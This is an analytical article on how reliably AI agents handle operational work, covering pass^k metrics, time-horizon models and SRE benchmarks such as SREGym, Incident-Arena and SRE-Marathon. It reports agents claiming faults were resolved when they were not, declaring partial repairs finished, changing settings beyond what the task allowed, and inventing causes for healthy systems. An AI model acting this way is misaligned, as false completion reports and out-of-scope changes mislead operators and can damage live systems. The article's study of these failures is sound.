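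The formula also assumes that errors are independent, but in practice they often cluster. Suppose a nightly backup still fails on 0.1% of nights, but always for ten nights in a row, because each fault persists until someone fixes it. Separate breakdowns are then a tenth as common, so the chance of a year without failure rises from 69% to about 96%. But each breakdown now means ten consecutive nights without a backup, which is much worse than missing ten scattered nights.

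### Two agents that both average 90%

Researchers use two measures for repeated attempts at a task. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and pass^k equals *p*^*k*. Pass@k is the relevant measure for a programmer who can try several patches and keep the best one, while pass^k is the relevant measure for a nightly backup, because every run matters.

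Two agents can both average a 90% success rate over ten tasks in different ways. An erratic agent succeeds 90% of the time on every task, while a steady agent always succeeds on nine tasks and always fails on the tenth.

| | Erratic agent | Steady agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 90% | 90% |
| At least one success in eight attempts (pass@8) | almost 100% | 90% |
| Eight successes in a row (pass^8) | 43% | 90% |

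An agent that consistently fails the same one of ten tasks is easier to use for unattended work than one that may fail any of the ten on any run. With the first agent, a team can try each task a few times, find the one that fails and give it to a person. The other nine then need little supervision. With the second, the team has to keep watching all ten.

There are two exceptions. If a reliable check can catch failures and a failed attempt does no harm, the erratic agent can try again. A second attempt raises its success rate to 99%, and a third to 99.9%, while retrying never helps the steady agent with its tenth task. The steady agent's advantage also depends on the same tasks coming back. If every incident is new and the steady agent can't handle one in ten, its chance of resolving eight in a row is 43%, the same as the erratic agent's.

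An average success rate can't distinguish these agents, so testers have to run each task several times and calculate pass^k for each task. The usual estimate is the share of possible groups of *k* runs in which every run succeeded. If an agent succeeds in four out of five runs, six of the ten possible pairs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%.

Real agents seem to be somewhere between the two. According to Zhao, Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's runs on one of METR's tasks had the same result in 83% of cases. If the runs had been independent, they would have agreed in about 60% of cases.

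### A constant rate of failure

Length can be treated in the same way as repetition. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a fixed chance of failing in each minute of a task, where the minutes are those a person would need. Its 50% time horizon, *T*_50, then works like the half-life of a radioactive element. The agent completes a task of length *t* with probability 2^(−*t*/*T*_50), and the length of task it completes with probability *p* is

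*T*_p = *T*_50 × ln(1/*p*) / ln 2

Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of doing Monday's work has a 25% chance of doing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord took the model's good fit to METR's data as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many steps that must all succeed, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. People's success rates fell more slowly than the model predicts. They completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours, so the model predicts about 6% at 12 hours, but they still completed more than 20%. Ord noted that mixing people of different ability could produce this slower decline.

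For a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 5.2 hours and a 99% horizon of 14 minutes. METR put Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, but Naam puts its 80% horizon at only about four hours. If it were as low as 3.1 hours, it would be 40% below the predicted 5.2 hours. The shortfall may be larger, because 16 hours is a lower bound for the 50% horizon.

The same mismatch appears across models, so it is unlikely to be noise in one model's figures. If the failure rate were constant, as Ord's model assumes, the 80% horizon would be about three times shorter than the 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues measured it at four to six times shorter. Agents therefore do worse on short tasks than Ord's model predicts.

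In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew his hypothesis, persuaded by a reanalysis that used the Weibull curve. This curve has an extra parameter, *k*, for how the failure rate changes during a task. The rate is constant if *k* is 1, falls if it is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. The estimates of *k* for AI models clustered around 0.6, and the estimate for people was about 0.37.

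The table shows what three curves imply for an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours. The last column is the expected number of failures in a year of nightly jobs that would each take a person five minutes.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Failures in 365 nights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 5.2 hours | 14 minutes | 1.3 |
| METR's curve with *β* = 1 | 4.0 hours | 10 minutes | 1.9 |
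| Weibull with *k* = 0.6 | 2.4 hours | 50 seconds | 11 |

The curves agree at 50% but differ greatly at the success rates that operational work requires. We can't tell from the data which is right. METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, but Ord considers the Weibull slightly more plausible before looking at the data. He calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

The failure counts are also averages over many different jobs. If an agent usually gets the same result each time it repeats a job, most five-minute jobs will run all year without trouble, and a week's trial would reveal the few that fail nearly every night.

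*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a reply to Ord, offers an explanation that treats a task's length as a measure of its difficulty, like a chess opponent's Elo rating, rather than as a number of steps. A long task would then be like a stronger opponent, whereas in Ord's model it is more like a longer series of games. If the reply is right, METR's curve doesn't show how an agent's errors build up over a year of easy jobs.

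### Whether agents fail less as they go on

The failure rate across a set of tasks can fall as the tasks go on, even when the risk of failure doesn't fall within any individual task. A falling rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that getting through the first hour of a long job makes an agent less likely to fail in the second.

Suppose an agent starts 100 long jobs. Half are hard, with a 50% chance of failure in each hour, and half are easy, with a 2% chance. In the first hour, 26 of the 100 jobs fail. By the fifth hour, nearly all the hard jobs have failed, so only about 5% of the remaining jobs fail in that hour. The hourly failure rate has fallen even though the risk in each job stayed the same.

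Zhao shows that such a mixture can reproduce METR's curve exactly whenever the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon or less. A curve like that therefore can't show that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on, because a failure rate that rises during each task could also have produced it.

Repeated runs can help show whether an agent's failure rate stays constant during a task. If each task has its own constant failure rate, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed should equal the chance that one run of a two-hour task succeeds. This holds for any mix of easy and hard tasks, as long as the mix is the same at both lengths. If the two short runs both succeed more often than the long one does, either the failure rate rises during a task or long tasks are harder for agents than the time they take humans suggests.

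Zhao applied this test to two sets of METR's records and found no convincing evidence of a falling failure rate for any model. In the older set, the results for all five leading models pointed to a rising rate. In the newer set, the results pointed the same way for three of the five leading models that Zhao could test on runs from separate batches. But when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on, none of the ten leading models' results pointed to a rising rate.

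Merlet Echavarría (2026), whom Zhao cites, fitted curves for the chance that four runs all succeed. Requiring four successes shortened the 50% horizon by a factor of 2.3 to 2.4 on average, whereas a constant failure rate would have shortened it by a factor of four. If operational work follows the same pattern, doing a one-hour job four times is less risky than doing a four-hour job once. Agents would then be better suited to backups than to long migrations, unless engineers can divide a migration into parts and check each one.

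This evidence is tentative. Zhao's paper is a preprint by a single author, who used AI assistants for much of the mathematics. Its results depend on assumptions that METR's data can't verify, such as that runs launched together don't share a cause of failure. Zhao proposes a better experiment, in which researchers would stop the same task at several points, run each version repeatedly, and plant errors to see whether the agent recovers. This experiment could also show whether an agent's earlier mistakes make later ones more likely.

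### How the Princeton study measured reliability

To measure how agents fail as well as how often, Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, writing code and reading files. In τ-bench, an agent serves simulated airline customers by changing records in a database, and a run succeeds if the final database matches the correct one. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used the other 26.

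Each agent attempted every task five times. Where possible, the researchers set the models to always choose the most likely next word, which removes deliberate randomness. They also tested the agents with five rewordings of each instruction, with changed data formats, and with faults such as timeouts and server errors injected into tool calls at a rate of 20%. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and another model, GPT-4o, checked the record for broken rules.

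The table gives the main score for each of the study's four dimensions, where *p* is an agent's success rate on one task over the five runs.

| Dimension | Main score |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome consistency, the average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)² |
| Robustness | Success rate under changed conditions ÷ normal success rate, with a maximum of 1 |
| Predictability | 1 − the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
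| Safety | 1 − (chance of a violation × average severity of violations) |

Outcome consistency is 1 if an agent always gets the same result on each task and 0 if every task is a coin toss. The steady agent described earlier would score 1 and the erratic one 0.64. An agent that failed every task would also score 1, so the score means little without the success rate. Measuring it over only five runs also overstates the consistency of erratic agents. A coin-tossing agent would average 0.2 instead of 0, because some sets of five would be lopsided by chance.

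This formula comes from the final version, published at the ICML conference in 2026, which corrects an error in the preprint. The 30% to 75% range for outcome consistency in Rabanser and colleagues' newsletter predates the correction.

The overall consistency score gives equal weight to outcomes, to the actions an agent takes and their order, and to the resources it uses. Overall reliability is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers report safety separately because an average could hide catastrophic harm by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time.

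Princeton University's dashboard gives these scores for GPT-5.5, one of the newest models in the study:

| | Success rate | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Overall reliability | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One benchmark | 62.8% | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| The other | 79.5% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

Nobody can calculate the chance of a year without failure from an overall score of 0.89, because the score isn't a probability. Rabanser and colleagues say that the engineering definition of reliability doesn't yet transfer directly to agents. An agent may receive any request in any environment, and people disagree about what counts as a failure. This is less of a problem for a nightly backup, where a team can specify the request, the environment and what counts as a failure.

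### What the study found

All the models had low outcome consistency, meaning that agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. The newest models did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Agents tended to take similar kinds of action each time but in a different order, and the amount of computing they used varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

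These results conflict with those of Bi and colleagues, whose stronger model gave far more consistent diagnoses than their weaker one. The type of work may explain the difference. Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench, where agents choose from a limited set of actions, but barely improved on GAIA's open-ended questions. If this gap exists because τ-bench tasks are more structured, agents should become reliable at routine deployments sooner than at handling unfamiliar incidents.

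An agent that varies the order of its actions may get around an obstacle that would stop a more rigid one, although its work is harder to audit. Raj and colleagues propose giving more weight to differences late in a run, because these suggest that the agent is still unsure what to do, whereas early differences may only show that it is gathering information.

Most models scored close to the maximum for robustness to faults and changed formats, but the fault test may have been too easy. In the researchers' published pseudocode, the software around the tool can retry a failed call up to three times before it passes the error on, so an error would reach the agent in only about 2% of calls. Rewording was a bigger problem, and several models did much worse on GAIA when the researchers rephrased questions in the style of a hurried user.

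Raj and colleagues found the opposite pattern, but they made larger changes to the environment. One change required the agent to fetch a bug's description from a simulated issue tracker instead of reading it in its instructions. Together the studies suggest that agents can handle a renamed field but not necessarily a changed procedure, and both are common in operational work.

Predictability combines calibration and discrimination. A well-calibrated agent that reports 80% confidence is right 80% of the time. An agent discriminates well if it is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. An agent that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't show which results to check. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, particularly Anthropic's. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but stagnated or got worse on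 GAIA. Even on τ-bench, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 could raise their success rates by declining the tasks they were least confident about, and the gains were modest. Tane's on-call proposal depends on this ability.

Safety improved most clearly. The newest models broke the rules much less often, and serious violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation on τ-bench. A high safety score can still be too low for live systems. The score weights violations at 0.25, 0.5 or 1 by severity, so GPT-5.5's 0.96 could mean serious violations in 4% of tasks or minor ones in 16%.

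The study is limited because neither benchmark involves operational work and the researchers used only one harness for each. The safety scores rely on another model's judgement, and a different weighting would change the overall scores. Turning off deliberate randomness may also have made agents look more reliable than they are in normal use.

### Whether enough capability makes consistency irrelevant

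Reliability needs to be measured separately from success rate, because two agents with the same success rate can fail in very different ways. Rabanser and colleagues point out that separate measurement would be unnecessary only for a model that never fails, and current models are far from perfect accuracy.

Their own formula partly supports the objection. An agent with an average success rate of *a* must have an outcome consistency of at least (2*a* − 1)². That minimum is 0.64 at a 90% success rate and 0.96 at 99%, so agents with very high success rates can differ only slightly on this measure.

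Over many repetitions, however, erratic and steady agents differ a great deal. The table shows the chance that a nightly job runs for a year without a failure. The calculation assumes that an erratic agent has the same success rate on every job, and that a steady agent always succeeds on some jobs and always fails on the rest.

| Average success rate | Erratic agent | Steady agent |
|---|---|---|
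| 99% | 2.6% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 69% | 99.9% |
| 99.99% | 96% | 99.99% |
| 99.999% | 99.6% | 99.999% |

Greater capability would therefore make consistency almost irrelevant for a nightly job only if it raised the success rate to about 99.99%. Rabanser and colleagues think high-stakes autonomous work requires between 99.9% and 99.999%, a range that includes this rate. A job that runs every minute would need a higher rate, since even at 99.999% an erratic agent would fail about five times a year.

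## Whether agents can keep a live system running

An agent on call works on a system that is already failing, while customers keep sending requests and other parts may break. Several benchmarks from 2026 test this by starting an application, damaging it and asking an agent to repair it. Agents repair nearly 80% of the failures on the easiest of these benchmarks and almost none on the hardest.

Most of these tests use Kubernetes, software that runs programs across a group of machines and restarts them when they crash. The applications consist of many small programs, called services, that send requests to one another over a network.

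### One failure at a time

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) has 90 problems, most of which involve a single fault such as a wrong port number. The agent has 30 minutes. It first submits a written diagnosis, which a language model grades against a checklist, and then tries to repair the system. The benchmark checks whether the fault is gone and the application is healthy. The table shows results over three runs of each problem. Stratus is an agent designed for operational work.

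| Agent | Model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both in one run | Both, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% | 53.7% |
| Stratus | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% | 39.6% |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 45.9% |
| Stratus | Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% | 26.7% |

The runs in the last column include brief disturbances unrelated to the fault, such as a program that crashes and restarts. Every agent pursued the first plausible anomaly it found, even when that was only noise. In several cases an agent found evidence of the real cause but disregarded it because it didn't fit the anomaly it was already pursuing. Hochstein predicted this fixation. He also predicted that an agent working alone would never escape it, but these agents often did. After a wrong diagnosis, they still repaired the system in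 22% to 62% of runs. Sometimes they saw that the failure persisted and tried another explanation, and sometimes they applied a standard remedy for the symptom without finding the cause.

Being able to try again helped Stratus a great deal. With Sonnet 4.6 and no noise, it averaged 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one. Clark and colleagues attribute its high repair rate to a mechanism that undoes a failed attempt before the next one. Claude Code, using the same model, diagnosed more failures than Stratus but repaired slightly fewer, which supports the engineering view.

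The agents did much worse on unfamiliar failures. Claude Code correctly diagnosed and repaired the problem in 61% of runs on problems borrowed from older benchmarks, but in only 28% of runs on 13 problems of new kinds. Codex's success rate fell from 58% to 15%. In one of the new problems, a disk intermittently failed to return data. Claude Code and Stratus blamed the application's error handling in every run, and neither proposed examining the disk.

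Another new problem was a retry storm, in which repeated attempts keep a system overloaded after the original cause has gone. The services were set to give up on a call after 50 milliseconds and retry up to 30 times. At 3,000 requests a second, a short slowdown can produce up to 93,000 attempts a second. The agents reliably noticed the retry settings, but none identified both the settings and the resource shortage that combined with them.

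Claude Code nevertheless restored service in 74% of runs on the new problems, though in most of those runs it did not diagnose the problem correctly. Restoring service might help an engineer on call at night, but someone would still have to find the cause before the problem recurred.

### Repairs that have to last

Incident-Arena, the benchmark by Fu and colleagues, defines a repair more strictly. Its 20 tasks use an online shop, a business management system and a chat service modelled on Slack. An agent gets an hour to make the repair. When it reports that it is done, the benchmark keeps traffic flowing for three minutes and measures errors and response times. It also restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again, and checks that the agent has not damaged data or changed anything outside the task. A trial passes only if it meets all these conditions.

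Fu and colleagues ran ten models at every available level of reasoning effort, three times per task, for 3,000 trials in total. They report a 64.3% pass rate for the best configuration. In the detailed results, GPT-6 Astra at its second-highest effort passed 36 of 60 trials, or 60%. The 64.3% figure may leave out four trials, since 36 passes in 56 trials would give that rate.

The next table averages each model's results over its effort levels. "Whole fix applied" means the agent took every action in the reference solution. An agent can occasionally pass with a different fix.

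| Model | Passed | Whole fix applied | Three passes in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.0% | 70.2% | 41.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.0% | 73.6% | 34.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44.0% | 59.7% | 24.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 39.3% | 66.0% | 17.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.3% | 58.8% | 18.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 35.7% | 48.0% | 14.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 30.7% | 49.8% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 28.0% | 48.1% | 9.1% |
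| Grok 4.7 | 26.3% | 62.8% | 9.5% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 25.6% | 23.3% | 9.0% |

Astra's successes were concentrated, with three tasks passed on all 15 attempts and four on none. Its rate of passing three times in a row is therefore twice the 21% it would be if Astra had the same 59% chance on every task. Opus 5.5 failed every attempt at one task that Astra always passed, but passed 87% of its attempts at one that Astra always failed. A team could gain from using both models if it had a reliable check to choose between their repairs. Letting one agent try after another has failed is riskier on a live system, since the first may have made things worse.

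The agents usually identified what needed to be done. They took their first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes, and in 55% of trials they applied the whole reference fix. Only 59% of the trials with the whole fix passed, and the other 672 failed.

In 340 of these, the service had not recovered. A fault can leave behind duplicate records or a long queue of unsent messages, and removing the cause doesn't clear them. Fu and colleagues describe these agents as stopping too early. But most of the services still did not recover during the three minutes of grading, so many of these agents needed to repair the damage rather than just wait longer.

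Another 329 trials failed a safety check, often because the agent spoiled its own repair. In 145 trials, the agent moved a maintenance job to a time that was still unsafe. In 38, it set the limit on database connections correctly but later raised it too high. Agents that stopped making changes after completing the fix passed 70% of the time, compared with 53% for those that continued. Agents that finished within two minutes of their last correct action passed 72% of the time, and those that took ten minutes or longer passed 19%.

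Fu and colleagues conclude that agents should test the repair under load and then leave it alone. The figures may exaggerate the benefit of stopping, because an agent that detects a remaining problem has good reason to continue. The same pattern appeared within eleven of the twelve tasks that had enough data, so the extra time harder tasks take doesn't fully explain it. But some attempts at the same task may already have been going worse when the agent decided whether to continue.

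Agents were also too quick to assume that one fix was enough. Twelve of the tasks contained more than one fault. Agents applied only part of the reference fix in 595 trials on these tasks. They reported that they had finished in 549 of those trials and passed in 15.

In a separate test, an outside process reintroduced a database fault about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 trials, the agent reported that it had resolved the fault. Each time, a write it tried had happened to succeed just before the fault returned.

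### How much better finishing would help

If every trial in which the agent applied the whole fix had passed, the pass rate would have risen from about 35% to 58%. Reminding agents to finish properly could not have helped in the other 42% of trials, where they neither applied the whole fix nor found another that worked. Better safeguards and greater skill could therefore both improve these results.

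Some models applied the whole fix about equally often but passed at very different rates. GPT-6 Sol applied it in 66% of its trials and Astra in 70%, but Sol passed 39% of all its trials and Astra passed 59%. Grok applied the whole fix in 63% of its trials and passed only 26% of them all. On the capability view this is encouraging, since it suggests that a better model can be better at completing a repair and leaving the system in order. Each model used its maker's own harness, except GLM-5.3, which used Claude Code, so the harness may explain some of the difference between companies. It doesn't explain the difference between Astra and Sol, which used the same version of Codex.

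More thinking time helped far less. Among the eight models with five effort levels, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest level to 43.8% at the highest, while the average cost of a trial more than doubled. The uncertainty range for the change was from a 4.8-point loss to a 13.8-point gain. Bi and colleagues found a similarly small benefit when they gave a model more time to diagnose incidents.

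The benchmark has only 20 tasks, 13 of which use the chat service, so it can't rank the leading models with confidence. The 95% range for the pass rate is 43% to 74% for Astra and 39% to 69% for Opus 5.5. The tasks were meant to expose weaknesses in leading models, so the rates may be lower than agents would achieve on ordinary incidents. No human engineers attempted the tasks for comparison. The paper's analysis of failures counts 1,948, while its pass rates imply 1,861, a difference too small to change the main finding. Half of the paper's authors work at Abundant AI or Adrenaline AI, and an independent team should repeat the study on more applications.

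### Sixty faults in an hour

In both benchmarks, the agent knows that something is wrong and can concentrate on it. In *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, an agent has to look after an application for a nominal 90 minutes and work out from a stream of alerts whether anything needs attention. About 60 faults begin during the first hour, at an increasing rate. On average, around six are active at once, and as many as 11 at the peak. Some faults arrive in code changes that have passed the application's tests.

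The agent gets a turn every two minutes and can work for up to 110 seconds. It can keep notes between turns. Each fault disappears by itself after 4 to 12 minutes, and the agent gets credit for a repair only if it finishes before then.

A fault earns a third of a point if the agent groups its alerts into a separate incident, another third if it then names the responsible service and faulty component, and the final third if it also repairs the fault. The score is

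100 × average of (*a* + *ab* + *abc*)/3

where *a*, *b* and *c* are 1 if the agent succeeded at grouping, locating and repairing, and 0 if it did not. The benchmark halves the score if the agent attempts a forbidden operation, but none did. An agent that grouped every alert correctly and did nothing else would score 33.3, so the score is much higher than the share of faults an agent handles.

Tian and colleagues tested ten methods on three applications, using Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna for the nine that need a language model. The table shows a selection.

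| Method | Model | Alerts grouped | Cause located | Repaired | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent | Kimi K2.5 | 77.5% | 49.1% | 1.7% | 41.3 |
| Runbook | None | 65.8% | 36.4% | 2.4% | 33.5 |
| Keep-agent | GPT-5.6 Luna | 65.6% | 31.3% | 1.7% | 31.3 |
| ReAct | Kimi K2.5 | 69.4% | 7.9% | 0.6% | 25.4 |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.2% | 13.8% | 2.3% | 20.4 |
| Claude Code | GPT-5.6 Luna | 40.7% | 7.0% | 0.0% | 14.3 |

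The runbook in second place is a fixed list of rules with no language model. It returns a service to its previous version if errors or delays rise, starts more copies if the service is unavailable, and restarts it for most other alerts. Keep-agent, the winner, also uses fixed rules to group alerts, then calls a model once per turn to suggest causes and repairs. In ReAct, Codex and Claude Code, the model chooses what to examine.

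Fixed procedures made agents worse at diagnosis in the study by Bi and colleagues, but they may have done well here because they save time. A rule sorts an alert instantly, while an agent that explores freely can spend most of a two-minute turn reading logs. However, each method ran on only one schedule of faults per application. ReAct's score on one application ranged from 7.3 to 20.1 across three schedules, so a lead of eight points over the runbook could be luck.

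No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults. Keep-agent was the only one to take any fault through all three stages, and it did so three times, once with Kimi and twice with Luna. For nearly every method that tried repairs, more than half of its actions reached a service with an active fault, but the remedy was usually wrong. ReAct, for example, made 46 changes with Kimi, and 44 of them reached faults that were never repaired.

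An agent can find the faulty service and still lose time trying the wrong fixes. In two runs with the same type of fault, an update had pointed a service to an unusable version of its program, and the right response was to roll back the update. Keep-agent did so within about three minutes, and the service recovered. Claude Code also found the affected service, but it first made two configuration changes that had no effect and submitted a third that the benchmark's safety rules rejected. It reached the rollback two minutes before the fault was due to disappear, which was too late to get credit.

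### What the low repair rate means

The repair rate was near zero, but the test was hard in ways that have little to do with an agent's judgement. Keep-agent's completed repairs with Kimi took a median of nearly eight minutes, so a fault that lasted four or five minutes would have ended before a typical repair was finished. Real faults usually last until someone fixes them. A service that had 60 separate faults in an hour would also be in serious trouble whoever was on call. No engineers tried the same schedule, so nobody knows what a good score is.

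The models tested on SRE-Marathon were also far from the best available. Tian and colleagues kept each run under $8 and chose cheap models because operations teams handle large volumes of alerts. In SREGym, the Stratus agent succeeded at both diagnosis and repair half as often with Kimi K2.5 as with Claude Sonnet 4.6, so Astra or Opus 5.5 might do considerably better on SRE-Marathon.

The same agent did improve when it had fewer faults to deal with. The table gives ReAct's results with Kimi.

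| Faults in the run | Faults repaired | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.0% | 38.9 |
| 10 | 18.3% | 34.8 |
| About 60 | 0.6% | 25.4 |

In the shorter runs, each fault stayed active until the end, which also gave the agent more time for each one, so the comparison can't separate the effect of time from the effect of overload. Either way, the agent still grouped alerts fairly well but mostly lost its ability to repair faults. Even with ten faults and no early deadline, its most common result was a change that did not fix the problem.

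SRE-Marathon also estimates whether users were better off than if the agent had done nothing. With Kimi, four methods seemed to make service 24% to 51% worse, while the same four with Luna seemed to improve it by 6% to 23%. These differences may be largely noise. The ORBIT agent never changed anything, yet service appeared 7% better with it on Kimi. OpsMem made only five changes in three runs and appeared to make service 24% worse. Each comparison relies on a single recording of the system without an agent. Several recordings would show how much service varies when no agent is running.

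### Why a right diagnosis doesn't produce a repair

*Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (Qi, Luan and colleagues, 2026) scores diagnosis and repair separately, using 302 recorded incidents from an online shop. For each incident, a model has to name the faulty service and the type of fault, then choose an action such as restarting a service, raising a memory limit or undoing a configuration change. The best results came from Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax, DeepSeek and GLM models that could draw on retrieved examples. They named the right service in 91.4% to 99.7% of incidents but chose a valid repair in only 36.8% to 60.3%. Even when a model identified both the service and the type of fault correctly, it chose an invalid action 39.5% to 62.0% of the time.

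In one incident, a fault in DNS, the system that turns a service's name into a network address, prevented the shopping cart from finding another service it needed. The valid repair was to correct the name lookup. Restarting the cart, though a natural response, would not have fixed the problem because the cart's program was sound.

The gap exists partly because the name of a fault doesn't contain enough information to choose a repair. When Qi and colleagues gave a simple table of rules the correct service and fault type for every incident, it chose a valid action in 59.9% of cases, almost the same as the best language model. To do better, a responder also has to know which setting to change, what value it should have and what the current state of the system allows. The agent in Cloud-OpsBench that blamed a wrong port without looking up the right one lacked this kind of detail.

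The benchmark may be too strict about which repair plans count as valid. When the researchers carried out Qwen's 302 repairs on a live system, 146 were both valid on paper and successful. The same number had been valid on paper, so every valid plan seems to have worked. But this figure doesn't show how many of the plans marked invalid would also have restored service. The benchmark also used faults from Chaos Mesh, a tool that deliberately disrupts programs. Clark and colleagues object to using such tools because the only real remedy for the disruption is to stop the tool.

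An agent can also find the source of a failure without understanding how it spread. Such an agent may repair the source and leave another affected service damaged. In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) examined 5,000 diagnostic runs by nine agents, most of them using a Qwen model. Even when agents had found the right source, they were better at listing the affected services than at working out how the fault had spread between them. Adding components that tied the agent's reasoning to the evidence and checked its conclusion raised accuracy by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points, so a better harness can make up for some of the model's weaknesses.

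Agents aren't always better at diagnosis than repair, though. In SREGym, two of the three agents with stronger results repaired more failures than they correctly diagnosed. They had half an hour and could see after each attempt whether the system had recovered. Qi's models had to commit to one plan, and the agents in SRE-Marathon had only a few short turns before a fault disappeared. The apparent gap between diagnosis and repair therefore depends on whether an agent can see the effect of a repair and try again.

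How often agents succeed also depends on how strictly the benchmark grades repairs. Clark and colleagues point out that a loop that keeps restarting programs can pass 8 of the 18 repair problems in ITBench, an older benchmark, because restarting clears the alert without fixing the fault. In 782 of the failures in Incident-Arena, the agent's change was in place when the agent finished but did not survive a restart or the next appearance of the trigger. A more lenient benchmark might have counted many of those as repairs.

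### Changes that nobody wanted

An agent can also do harm by changing the wrong thing. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tests agents of the same kind as Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode on harmless but vague operational requests, such as removing the old servers without being told which ones are old. Fu and colleagues report that agents acted on the wrong target or went beyond the request in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs. The requests were deliberately vague, so the rate would be lower for precise ones. But alerts are also vague. An alert may report that orders are slow without specifying what the responder may change.

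In 448 failures, agents in Incident-Arena made changes to settings that the task did not allow, even though their permissions were narrow. Most of these changes were to a part of the system unrelated to the fault, and tighter permissions could have blocked them. In 57 cases, however, the agent changed the right setting by too much. Permission to edit a setting doesn't restrict how far the agent can change it, so the system would also need a limit on the setting's value.

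*InfraBench* (2026) tests agents on deploying, recovering and migrating systems, and checks the results under sustained load and after a restart. Across 18 configurations, agents often got the system working again but failed to meet later requirements. An administrator who takes over such a system may not discover what the agent left undone until the next failure.

An agent on call must also recognise when nothing is wrong. ORCA-bench, which uses recorded data, has 1,079 tasks, of which 195 contain no fault. Fu and colleagues report that the weakest model tested invented an implausible cause in 40% of its reports. Agents in that benchmark only write reports, but one with permission to make repairs might act on an invented cause and break a healthy service.

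The strongest evidence here for the sceptics comes from DBA-Bench, because it compares agents most directly with the people they would replace. The benchmark contains 106 problems on live PostgreSQL databases. According to Fu and colleagues' summary, human database administrators safely repaired 99 of them (93.4%) and the best automated method 19 (17.9%). But DBA-Bench covers only one kind of database, and it dates from July 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. *DiagDBench* (2026), a newer benchmark with 454 test cases on two database systems, also found persistent limitations in several database agents.

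### Agents already on sale

Companies sell agents for this work despite these results. Tian and colleagues list Amazon's AWS DevOps Agent and Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent among deployed products but tested neither. The makers of Devin Oncall claim that it answers alerts first and passes them to a person when needed, which is the arrangement Tane proposed. Datadog, a monitoring company, claims "frontier performance at a fraction of the cost" for its operations model, Scout 1.0. Clark and colleagues say that the releases of Devin Oncall and Scout 1.0 both used SREGym. A good score on it would be meaningful, but it would not show that repairs survive a restart or that the agent can handle several incidents at once.

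Accounts from Palcuie and from teams surveyed by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues suggest that firms mostly let agents investigate problems and have their own staff make the repairs. This uses agents for the part of the job where they score best, though the firms may have chosen it simply out of caution.

A vendor's count of resolved incidents can overstate what an agent accomplished, because some alerts clear by themselves. If an agent closes 80 of 100 alerts without help, but 60 of those 80 would have cleared anyway, it resolved only 20 of the 40 that needed a response. The count would be useful if the vendor also published how many incidents came back within a month, how often an engineer had to reverse the agent's changes, and how many alerts clear when nobody does anything.

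### A fairer test of an agent on call

Existing benchmarks leave out combinations that would be easy to try. Researchers could run SRE-Marathon with the leading models, let each fault continue until someone repairs it, and give the same schedule to a team of experienced engineers. If the engineers also repaired few faults, the 2.4% figure would mostly reflect how severe the schedule is. If they repaired most of them and the best agents still repaired almost none, the sceptics' case would be much stronger.

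Changing the Incident-Arena harness would test the engineering view. The harness could accept a repair as finished only after the service had stayed healthy for ten minutes and survived a restart, and could block further changes unless a measurement got worse. At present, 59% of the trials with the whole fix pass. If the same models passed 90% of them under these rules, much of the trouble with unfinished and spoiled repairs would have an engineering solution. A new model reaching 90% without the rules would support the capability view.

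Any such gains would need confirmation on applications the models have not trained on. *DiagDBench* includes 6,940 incidents for training agents, and Clark and colleagues plan to adapt SREGym for training too. Developers may therefore soon have models that are very good at handling the faults in these benchmarks. That would make agents more useful for common failures, but their performance dropped steeply on SREGym's 13 new problems, which is a reason to test them on faults that appear in no training set.

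## What recorded production failures show

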